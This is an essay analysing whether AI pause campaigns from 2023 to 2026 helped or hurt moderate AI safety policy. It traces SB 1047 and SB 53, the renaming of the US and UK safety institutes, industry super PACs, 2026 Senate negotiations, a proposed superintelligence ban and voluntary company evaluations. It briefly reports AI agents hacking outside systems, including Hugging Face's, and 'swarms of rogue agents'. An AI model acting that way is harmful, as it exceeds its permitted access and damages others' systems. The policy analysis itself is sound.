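AI researchers' support for safety work barely changed after the pause letter of March 2023, but several governments took up AI safety within months. In 2025 some of them backed away from it. Pause campaigners could have contributed to both shifts. To judge how much, it helps to ask of each episode whether moderates gained or lost money, access for testers or binding rules; whether decision-makers mentioned pause campaigners; and what else could have produced the same result.

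A governor who acts because of a campaign to pause AI has little reason to credit it, so the campaign may have had an effect even if official statements don't mention it. If linking a bill to people who want to halt AI is a good way to defeat it, though, lobbyists who oppose regulation should be doing so in their letters, many of which are public.

### From the pause letter to the Bletchley summit

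The letter was narrower than its title, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, suggests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the six-month pause would have covered only the training of models larger than GPT-4, not other AI research or products already on the market. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. They included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, whose research institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

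FLI had also put moderate requests in the letter. A year later, FLI's executive director repeated them in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024): safety protocols audited by independent experts, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. A politician who thought a pause absurd could still support some of these.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In a TIME article that March, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing unauthorised data centres. When a reporter at a White House briefing quoted his prediction that everyone on Earth would die, people in the room laughed. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a much milder one-sentence statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside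 pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Moderates had gained much by early November 2023. President Biden signed an executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government and calling for better tools for evaluating models. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries promised to cooperate on safe development, and launched its AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. The companies did not pause, and Aguirre complained that they had, if anything, sped up.

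Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. Aguirre listed the executive order, the summit and the EU's AI Act as parts of a flurry of activity, but did not say that the letter had caused them. The letter did not cause the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, though it may have affected the rules for general-purpose models that legislators added later.

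There is better evidence of what decision makers had in mind in Britain. In a speech a week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted in full the extinction statement, which company heads had signed and which did not call for a halt. In the same speech he announced the AI Safety Institute and said that Britain would not rush to regulate, so he offered evaluations partly as a reason to put off binding rules. This helped evaluators, but it less obviously helped people who wanted legislation.

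The pause letter may have helped bring about the extinction statement. Bengio signed both, and a company head who could never have signed the first may have found the second an easy way to show concern. This would be a kind of contrast effect, but nobody has shown that the statement depended on the letter.

Several other things were pushing governments in the same direction. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Earlier in March, before the letter came out, the British government had announced the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. In May, before the extinction statement came out, Sunak discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had become more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which an AI is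 the villain.

The letter probably did speed things up by getting AI risk into the news, but it is impossible to say by how much, since the models were also making news every week. There is stronger evidence that pause campaigning did not seriously harm moderate safety work. A proposal to bomb data centres, about as extreme as a lawful campaigner could make, appeared in a famous magazine under the name of one of the best-known people in the field. If such proposals strongly discredited moderates by association, officials would probably have kept their distance from AI safety for a while, but they organised a summit on it instead.

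### What the opponents of SB 1047 wrote

Moderates lost their next big contest, over California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), developers would have had to protect these models against unauthorised access, take "reasonable care" to avoid the risk of critical harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down.

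This bill was moderate by the definition used here. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported it in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, calling it the "bare minimum" and noting that developers would not need a licence. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May. In July, Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he hadn't appreciated how toxic the division over AI was.

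Some opponents attacked SB 1047 by criticizing its supporters' beliefs. The newsletter From the New World called the bill the work of "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who believed in human extinction and paid the salaries of staff at the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* tied the bill to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has funded much AI safety work, and alleged that the Center had practically drafted the bill.

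The letters that companies and politicians sent were more restrained:

- The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener 14 pages on startups, open-source models, Chinese competition and the US Constitution.
- Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes.
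- After Wiener amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly Speaker that the science of testing was still too immature and that the subject belonged to the federal government.
- NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which seven other groups also signed, called the harms "entirely theoretical".

The table compares these letters with the message in which Governor Gavin Newsom explained his veto, Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*.

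| Document | Main objections | Mentions extinction or existential risk? | Mentions campaigns to halt AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, August 2 | Startups, open models, China, legal vagueness | No | No |
| Lofgren, August 7 | Immature science, open models, California's economy | Yes, as hypothetical | No |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, August 19 | Immature science, open models, federal role, China | No | No |
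| NetChoice and others, August | Regulates development instead of misuse | Yes, to deny it | No |
| Newsom's veto, September 29 | Ignores smaller models and how people use them | No | No |

Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, repeated the complaint about existential risks in an August 15 letter to Newsom, quoted in Roll Call (2024). *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from the trade associations SIIA and CTA, was about innovation, the state's economy and national security.

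*Open Letter*, a petition for a veto, does contain a hint of the pause campaign. It had 228 signatures, a few of them duplicates, and signatories could add messages to the governor. Most of these messages were about open-source software and startups. One signatory complained of "doomsayers" and another of fear-mongering. Evan Zimmerman, who runs a company called Edge, wrote that many of the bill's supporters saw it as a way to slow AI down. This is the accusation we would expect if pause campaigners were discrediting moderates, but only one of the dozens of messages made it, and the professional lobbyists, who presumably knew what would persuade a governor, did not use it.

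Yann LeCun of New York University signed the petition, as did professors at Berkeley and Stanford. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley argued that the bill would end the open development of models and so damage AI safety research. Researchers who object on those grounds would probably have opposed the bill even if nobody had proposed a pause.

Lofgren's complaint is harder to dismiss because she favoured AI regulation in general and supported parts of this bill, so she was the sort of legislator moderates needed. The bill's association with fears of extinction seems to have put her off, though she had several other objections. But the bill's co-sponsor had organised the extinction statement, and the stigma came from a fear that many moderates share and had expressed publicly, whether or not anyone was demanding a halt. Blaming the pause campaign would require evidence that it had made this fear less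 respectable.

In their letters, the bill's opponents also did not use FLI's involvement against it, though they easily could have. FLI was the organisation behind the pause letter, and its head, Aguirre, was openly defending the bill. Semafor quoted him warning that people should not confuse the interests of technology companies and investors with the public's.

### The veto

Newsom accepted that there was a problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also wanted the rules to depend on how and where people used a system.

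Taken literally, Newsom's stated reasons for the veto are arguments for regulating more models. They may not be his real reasons, since *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the industry had been telling him that some of them might leave.

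The veto message also repeats Lofgren's wording. She had written in August that she supported rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom uses the same seven words to praise federal work on AI. His office had probably read her objections. If so, it kept her demand for evidence and left out her remark about existential risks. When Lofgren welcomed the veto, she stressed evidence and the federal role, according to the House Science Committee Democrats.

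AI companies were divided over SB 1047. Anthropic (2024) wrote in a letter that the amended bill addressed "real and serious concerns" about catastrophic risk and that complying with it would probably be feasible. In August, at the height of the lobbying, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to new models before release. Moderates gained these voluntary evaluations around the time they lost the bill, which would have made audits compulsory.

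### Why a narrower bill succeeded

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The two bills differ most in how much they require of companies.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| Outside auditors | Required | Not required |
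| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Public computing project (CalCompute) | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break the rules, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Government Technology reported that the disclosure rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, a threshold that addressed some of the complaints about the law's effect on startups.

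The law was a real gain for regulation but a small one for evaluators, because a company must now describe its safety tests but need not let METR or anyone else carry them out. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, writing that its disclosure rules replaced the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and that most of the new duties matched what leading companies already did.

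PauseAI kept protesting and recruiting for another year, and on September 16, less than two weeks before the signing, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If association with radicals caused SB 1047's defeat, SB 53 should have been at least as likely to fail. The obvious differences between the two cases were the bill itself, its supporters and the governor's own position.

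After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on frontier models. In June 2025 they recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, as the California State Senate noted in announcing Wiener's revised bill. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) credited their report with providing a roadmap and pointed to the lack of a national AI policy, but did not mention any campaigners.

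In the model, a legislature passes a law if pL > c + d, where pL is the threat of a larger campaign, c is the cost of the law and d is the stigma attached to it. SB 53 had a much lower c, which is enough to explain why it passed without any change in the threat or the stigma.

Pause campaigners could still have helped SB 53. da Rui and Fournes argue that an organised constituency for AI safety benefits any serious safety policy, and some of the people who called legislators about the bill may well have been pause campaigners. Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* describes supporters of that earlier bill musing, after its veto, about allying with unions and other critics of technology to pass something much broader. A governor might prefer SB 53 to that, but the idea came from moderates, and nothing in Newsom's statements suggests that it worried him.

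SB 1047 itself is the most likely radical flank here. A disclosure bill looks modest next to one with audits, shutdowns and liability, and Anthropic promoted the disclosure bill by making that comparison. Moderates may be able to create this contrast themselves by asking for more than they expect to get, even if nobody demands a halt.

### The turn of 2025

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. His vice president later told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and within five months of the inauguration the British and American governments had both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. People who think pause campaigns do harm could see these events as the backlash they had warned about.

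In a backlash against pause advocacy, officials would probably complain about people who want to stop AI, and would cut the work closest to campaigners' fears, such as tests for catastrophic risks. Officials who mainly wanted growth and an advantage over other countries would probably talk about investment, China and European regulation, and would have good reason to keep testing for threats to national security.

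In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's order, which it described as a barrier to innovation that imposed left-wing ideas. Vice President JD Vance took up the same themes in Paris on February 11, saying he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" and that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. He warned that overregulation could prevent a new industrial revolution and promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias, PBS reported. He also criticized the EU's rules for online platforms, but said that not all safety concerns would "go out the window", according to The Daily Signal (2025).

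Vance was suspicious of those who ask for safety rules, and the ones he named were large companies. From the New World quotes him as saying that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, the government should wonder whom it would benefit. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, inferred that Vance might accept light rules aimed at extreme risks if big technology companies didn't write them, though he admits in *Emergency blog post* that he was partly reading between the lines. Vance's suspicion applies to moderates who work closely with AI companies, but hardly to PauseAI, which wants those companies to stop.

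R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* does connect the speech with pause advocacy, noting that some groups had used the earlier summits to press for slowing or pausing AI. So at least some people around this debate associated the word "safety" with a halt, and that association may partly explain Vance's remark about hand-wringing. But R Street mostly praised him for rejecting European regulation.

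### What the institutes lost and kept

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, three days after Vance spoke. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the new name as a way to support economic growth and protect the public from crime and national security threats. He said the institute's work would not change. It would study whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would gain a team on criminal misuse. It would not study bias or freedom of speech.

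Kyle (2025) gave Parliament much the same explanation ten days later. The same day, a minister also repeated the warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). The government was still willing to voice a concern close to what pause campaigners fear most.

Britain may have been trying to please Washington. It had also declined, like the United States, to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. A British spokesman said the decision was "not about the U.S." and that the text did not deal properly with national security (Newsday, 2025). At the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards welcomed the new name as a sign that other countries were adopting Vance's way of talking about AI.

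The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to resist "burdensome" foreign rules on American technology. But he also told it to make voluntary testing agreements with companies and to lead evaluations of risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

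These choices are the best evidence about the governments' motives. Both kept the tests for catastrophic misuse, the part of the institutes' work closest to the concerns of people who fear disaster. Britain dropped its work on bias, which pause campaigners rarely emphasise. A backlash against "doomers" would more likely have cut the misuse tests and kept the work on bias. Commercial and geopolitical aims, together with the American right's hostility to anything resembling censorship, explain the choices much better.

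The result for moderates was a loss in regulation and status, but little loss in evaluations. The loss in regulation was also limited. Congressional Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws, and Thierer defended this moratorium in testimony as a way to help American companies invest and compete with China. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July 2025, which left California free to pass SB 53. Transformer reported in late 2025 that the EU was about to weaken and delay the AI Act, which had been moderates' largest success.

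### Leading the Future

In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Its stated purpose was to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose the others. Transformer reports that it had more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

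Leading the Future is unlikely to be a reaction to the pause campaign, given the sums involved. PauseAI had spent under $600,000 in total by 2026, and Leading the Future started with more than 160 times that amount. Andreessen Horowitz had stakes in nearly 100 AI developers when it wrote to Wiener in 2024, and its 14-page letter focused on the costs that a moderate bill would impose on such companies. It would have had the same reasons to fund a super PAC without a pause campaign.

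The network's first prominent target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress who had not campaigned for a halt. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, which required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a version of the bill close to SB 53 in December 2025. Moderates attract this kind of opposition because they are the ones who get laws passed.

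Such an opponent might still use pause campaigners to discredit moderates by association, for example with an advertisement linking a supporter of audits to a demand to shut down AI. $100 million would pay for many such advertisements. A study of this effect in American elections would best start with what these groups broadcast and whether their claims changed voters' minds.

### Following the money, as Haines did

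Haines inferred from the growth of moderates' outside income that Black militants had helped them. Repeating his analysis for AI would require the yearly income of both camps, which funders' announcements don't provide. They mix annual budgets with multi-year pledges, and some count money that others have already announced. The table lists some of the larger commitments to safety research and testing beside the main pause campaigns, but adding up the amounts would give a misleading total.

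| Year | Main pause campaigns | Money for safety research and evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None of any size | FTX Future Fund, a large new donor, begins giving in February and collapses in November |
| 2023 | FLI's letter and Yudkowsky's article (March); PauseAI begins (spring) | Britain: initial £100 million for its AI taskforce (April). AI companies and foundations: more than $10 million for a joint safety fund (October) |
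| 2024 | PauseAI protests in several countries (May) | United States: up to $10 million for its AI Safety Institute (March). Britain: £8.5 million in research grants (May) |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares's book (September); FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence (October) | Open Philanthropy, a foundation: $40 million call for technical research (February). Britain: £15 million for research on AI alignment (July) |

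Government funding grew from almost nothing in 2022, when neither country had a testing institute. The table gives Haines's view little support beyond that. The largest item, Britain's £100 million, came a month after the pause letter, but it was for a taskforce that the government had announced before the letter and that was also meant to build up the country's own AI industry. The two big commitments of 2025 came before that year's main pause campaigns. Britain's £15 million came five months after "safety" was dropped from the institute's name, which supports Kyle's claim that the work would go on.

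Changes in philanthropic funding are even harder to interpret. The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had funded a good deal of AI safety work, left a funding gap in 2023 that was unrelated to protest. If other donors filled that gap, their giving would have risen just as the pause campaign began, and the increase would look like a positive radical flank effect.

There is also no split in AI like the one Haines found, in which donors left the radicals but not the moderates. PauseAI has worked on "very little money", in da Rui and Fournes's words, so it never had many donors to lose. Most of FLI's wealth comes from cryptocurrency worth about $665 million that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it in 2021, two years before the pause letter. If FLI counts as radical, the radicals had one of the largest fortunes in AI safety before they made their best-known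 demand; otherwise they have had almost no money.

Even a clear jump in moderates' income might have a cause other than pause activism. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. One of its founders, Brad Carson, also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation. In Haines's accounts, the gift would appear as a large donation to moderates at a time of growing pause activism. But Public First Action exists largely to oppose Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, so the gift was probably more a response to that super PAC than to campaigns to halt AI.

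## Pause proposals and safety legislation from September to December 2026

In September 2026, senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill while Sanders and Casar prepared a bill to pause advanced AI. If calls for a pause make Congress more or less willing to regulate, there should be some sign of it in those weeks. But many other things happened at the same time, and most of them got far more attention than PauseAI ever had.

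### From the summer's incidents to the Senate talks

Over the summer, AI agents had hacked into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. In a post on X, he warned that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade.

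A day later, the post had more than 115 million views (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares vested, so it was hard to dismiss his warning as promotion for the company. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. Coxon was warning of a danger rather than campaigning for a halt, and many moderates share his fear.

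On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. The main negotiators were Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Aides quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) said the bill built on legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had moved out of committee in the previous Congress.

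The draft would have placed a "duty of care" on developers of the most capable models. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. A few days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of these risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons.

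By September 14, the heads of some of the largest AI companies had called for slower development, and AI-related shares fell around the world. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was among the most outspoken. Trump replied that day that fears of AI destroying humanity were a "hoax", and said the government already had enough power over the companies. On September 15, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China.

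### What the coalition and the sponsors of the ban asked for

On September 16, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. ARI (2026), short for Americans for Responsible Innovation, published the letter. Its signatories included most of the moderate advocacy groups, along with organisations that do not specialise in AI, such as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They set out the least they would accept in a federal law:

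- The government, and not the companies, must set binding safety standards.
- Independent auditing of advanced models must be mandatory.
- Federal law must leave states free to add rules of their own.

A week later, Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

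| | Sanders and Casar's bill | Senate draft | Coalition's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development of the most advanced AI | Pauses until rules exist; superintelligence banned for good | Continues | Continues |
| Who decides what is safe enough | A new federal department | Companies first, under a duty to take reasonable precautions | The government |
| Checks on models | Federal review before development and before release | Government auditors, if the commerce secretary sends them | Mandatory independent audits |
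| Power to stop a release | No release without approval | Government may block it; companies may go to court | Enforceable standards, with no specific power named |

The coalition asked for more than the Senate draft offered. The draft's duty of care would have let companies make the first judgement about which precautions were reasonable, and the draft would have overridden some state laws. So moderates had reasons to be unhappy with the negotiations apart from anything Sanders was doing.

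The bill also contains most of what the coalition wanted. A senator who rejected the pause could still adopt its idea of government rules and checks before release. The biggest practical difference is that the coalition would let development continue while officials wrote the standards, and Sanders and Casar would not.

Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, but its reach would depend heavily on definitions. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that frontier models already write their own internal code. A strict department might conclude that some existing systems were illegal, which makes the bill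 more radical than its title suggests.

### How the moderates kept their distance

The Alliance for Secure AI had signed the coalition's letter. A week later its chief executive, Steinhauser, declined to endorse the ban and asked for something "more measured", and senators could consult the letter to see what he meant. He differentiated himself only mildly from the ban's sponsors, since he shared their concern but disagreed about the remedy.

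The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, also signed the moderate letter, as did Malo Bourgon of MIRI in his own name. PauseAI did not sign it. A suspicious senator could take the Institute's signature as proof that audits are the first step towards a ban, especially since the letter describes its demands as a minimum. But a more sympathetic senator could conclude that even people who want a prohibition would accept a much weaker law.

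The list of signatories is modest evidence against the idea that pause campaigners discredit the groups that work with them. Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies have reputations to protect and didn't need to sign alongside the organiser of the 2023 pause letter, so they evidently didn't think the connection would do them much harm. But this is evidence about potential allies, and senators may see it differently.

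### What the order of events can show

Reporters described the Senate draft nearly two weeks before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, so the unveiling cannot have caused senators to start negotiating or to choose a duty of care.

The demand for a ban may still have influenced the Senate talks. Roll Call noted that the sponsors had announced their proposal earlier in September, and Common Dreams was already reporting a poll about it around the time that news of the talks came out. By September 15, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had listed Sanders's ban among the AI proposals before Congress. The negotiators almost certainly knew about the proposal, and the threat of a ban can affect negotiations before anyone drafts the legal text.

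Still, the Senate bill's earlier history is a reason not to give the ban much credit. Thune and Klobuchar had been working on related legislation since the previous Congress, and Democrats had been arguing for months about how far to go. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group pursuing compromise with Republicans and another pursuing sweeping regulation.

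*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 11 that senators disagreed about how far the safety legislation should go. That was 12 days before the bill's unveiling, so the unveiling did not start this disagreement.

The two proposals probably have a common cause. Sanders argued that if the industry's own leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their systems more advanced. The coalition cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers as its reasons for demanding binding standards. Warnings from insiders and misbehavior by AI agents strengthened the case for both a ban and audits, so the fact that both proposals gained ground in September doesn't show that one helped the other.

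### Incidents, insiders and the election

In the Axios article *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reported that warnings from several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had revived older bipartisan bills and prompted new efforts. As first published, the article dated the change to the week in which the employees spoke out. It also quoted a letter to congressional leaders from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who wanted a vote on their bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI. The senators wrote that attacks by swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do. Solender did not credit pause campaigners with any of these developments.

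As in California, lawmakers' silence about pause campaigners proves little about the campaigners' influence, but the incidents and the warnings would have been enough to cause this reaction on their own. The incidents made the danger believable, and the warnings seem to have made it urgent, since the hacking was public by July but the burst of activity came in the week after Coxon resigned. Congress's summer break may explain some of that delay.

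The approaching election gave politicians another reason to act. ABC News reported that possible presidential candidates had rushed to publish AI plans. One of them, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on September 18 to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. The order was a gain for moderates from a governor who had vetoed compulsory audits two years earlier. It came after Sanders had announced his ban, but AI had just become a national issue, and an ambitious governor could see the advantage of acting on it without a radical flank.

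Ambition is a better explanation for why politicians wanted to be seen acting on AI than for what they proposed. Voters anxious about AI could have rewarded either Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, who announced a plan to regulate it, or Sanders, who wanted to stop part of it.

The company heads' motives are also open to dispute. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending investors' money so fast. If so, neither campaigners nor fear of catastrophe prompted the company heads to call for one. The suggestion is somewhat plausible, because a slowdown that bound every company would let each spend less without falling behind. But it doesn't explain why Coxon left before his shares vested.

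Pause campaigners may have had a slower influence that such a short period cannot reveal. They had spent more than three years making the idea of a halt familiar, and some of the AI company employees who endorsed the bill may have first heard the idea from them. One of those employees, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said that "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the present course. Researchers would need to ask these employees how they formed their views before crediting the campaign.

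### Why the talks stalled

On the day the coalition sent its letter, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of congressional action before the midterms as essentially gone. The House had one week of business scheduled before the November 3 election, and the Senate had about three.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the talks had reached a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that there was still no bipartisan agreement on the bill.

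Part of the disagreement was about state laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed a light-touch bill and did not want a weak federal standard to replace stronger state ones. The coalition took the same position. Republicans wanted industry to have a large role in writing any standard, and John Barrasso, the party's second-ranking senator, saw no solution close enough to reach a vote. Senators would have had these ordinary disputes about regulation even if nobody had proposed a ban.

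Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reported on October 1 that a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. The Senate passed two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, so the objection was to the AI bill rather than to Warner.

President Trump had suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI, so even a bill that both parties supported was unlikely to become law. The earlier inequality, pL > c + d, leaves out this obstacle. Senators might have feared a growing movement enough to pass an audit law, but Trump would have had to fear it too, or two-thirds of each chamber would have had to vote to override his veto.

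### Trump's alternative to a law

Trump also opposed the international agreements that most pause proposals depend on. At the United Nations, the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, he repeated his objection to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The United States and China agreed that week to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said afterwards that he hadn't wanted to do anything with China, because America was leading.

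The president's refusal to negotiate a treaty weakens the threat of a pause. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. If those people will accept a pause only as part of a treaty, companies have little reason to make concessions to avoid a pause while the president refuses to negotiate.

Trump preferred a voluntary accord, which he signed at the White House on September 29, the day news of the stalled talks came out. The other signatories were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external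 auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to review the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

Moderates got a version of something they had asked for, but without the legal force that mattered most to them. Two weeks earlier, the coalition had written that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. The accord does include a statement that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time", which moderates can quote later. Some companies, however, were already doing part of what they promised.

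The accord also illustrates a risk of the contrast effect. Next to a ban, a voluntary promise can look as moderate as an audit law. When Johnson rejected a moratorium on September 15, he saw self-regulation by the companies as the reasonable alternative. If the demand for a halt moved anyone towards a compromise that month, it may have moved them towards the one the industry preferred. There is no direct evidence of such a shift, and Trump and Johnson both had long-standing reasons to favour self-regulation.

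### The lawsuit over slowing down

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over their leaders' public support for a slowdown. The subscribers argued that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts who answered a question about this opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

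The suit could hurt moderates if it makes companies' lawyers nervous about any joint work, including shared testing standards. That harm would come from statements by company heads, so blaming PauseAI for it would be hard to justify. The suit should matter less for evaluations, because an agreement between one company and an outside tester does not involve a competitor. A law requiring every company to slow down or accept audits would also avoid much of the problem, so companies that want to slow down have a reason to prefer legislation.

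### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Moderates made their clearest gains of the autumn in outside evaluation. On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

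OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which test or study AI models. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The agreements came soon after months of pressure, so they look like concessions. Some of the pressure came from moderates. Senators were discussing compulsory audits, which gave companies a good reason to show that voluntary ones worked. The accord of September 29 had also committed both companies to an external auditor.

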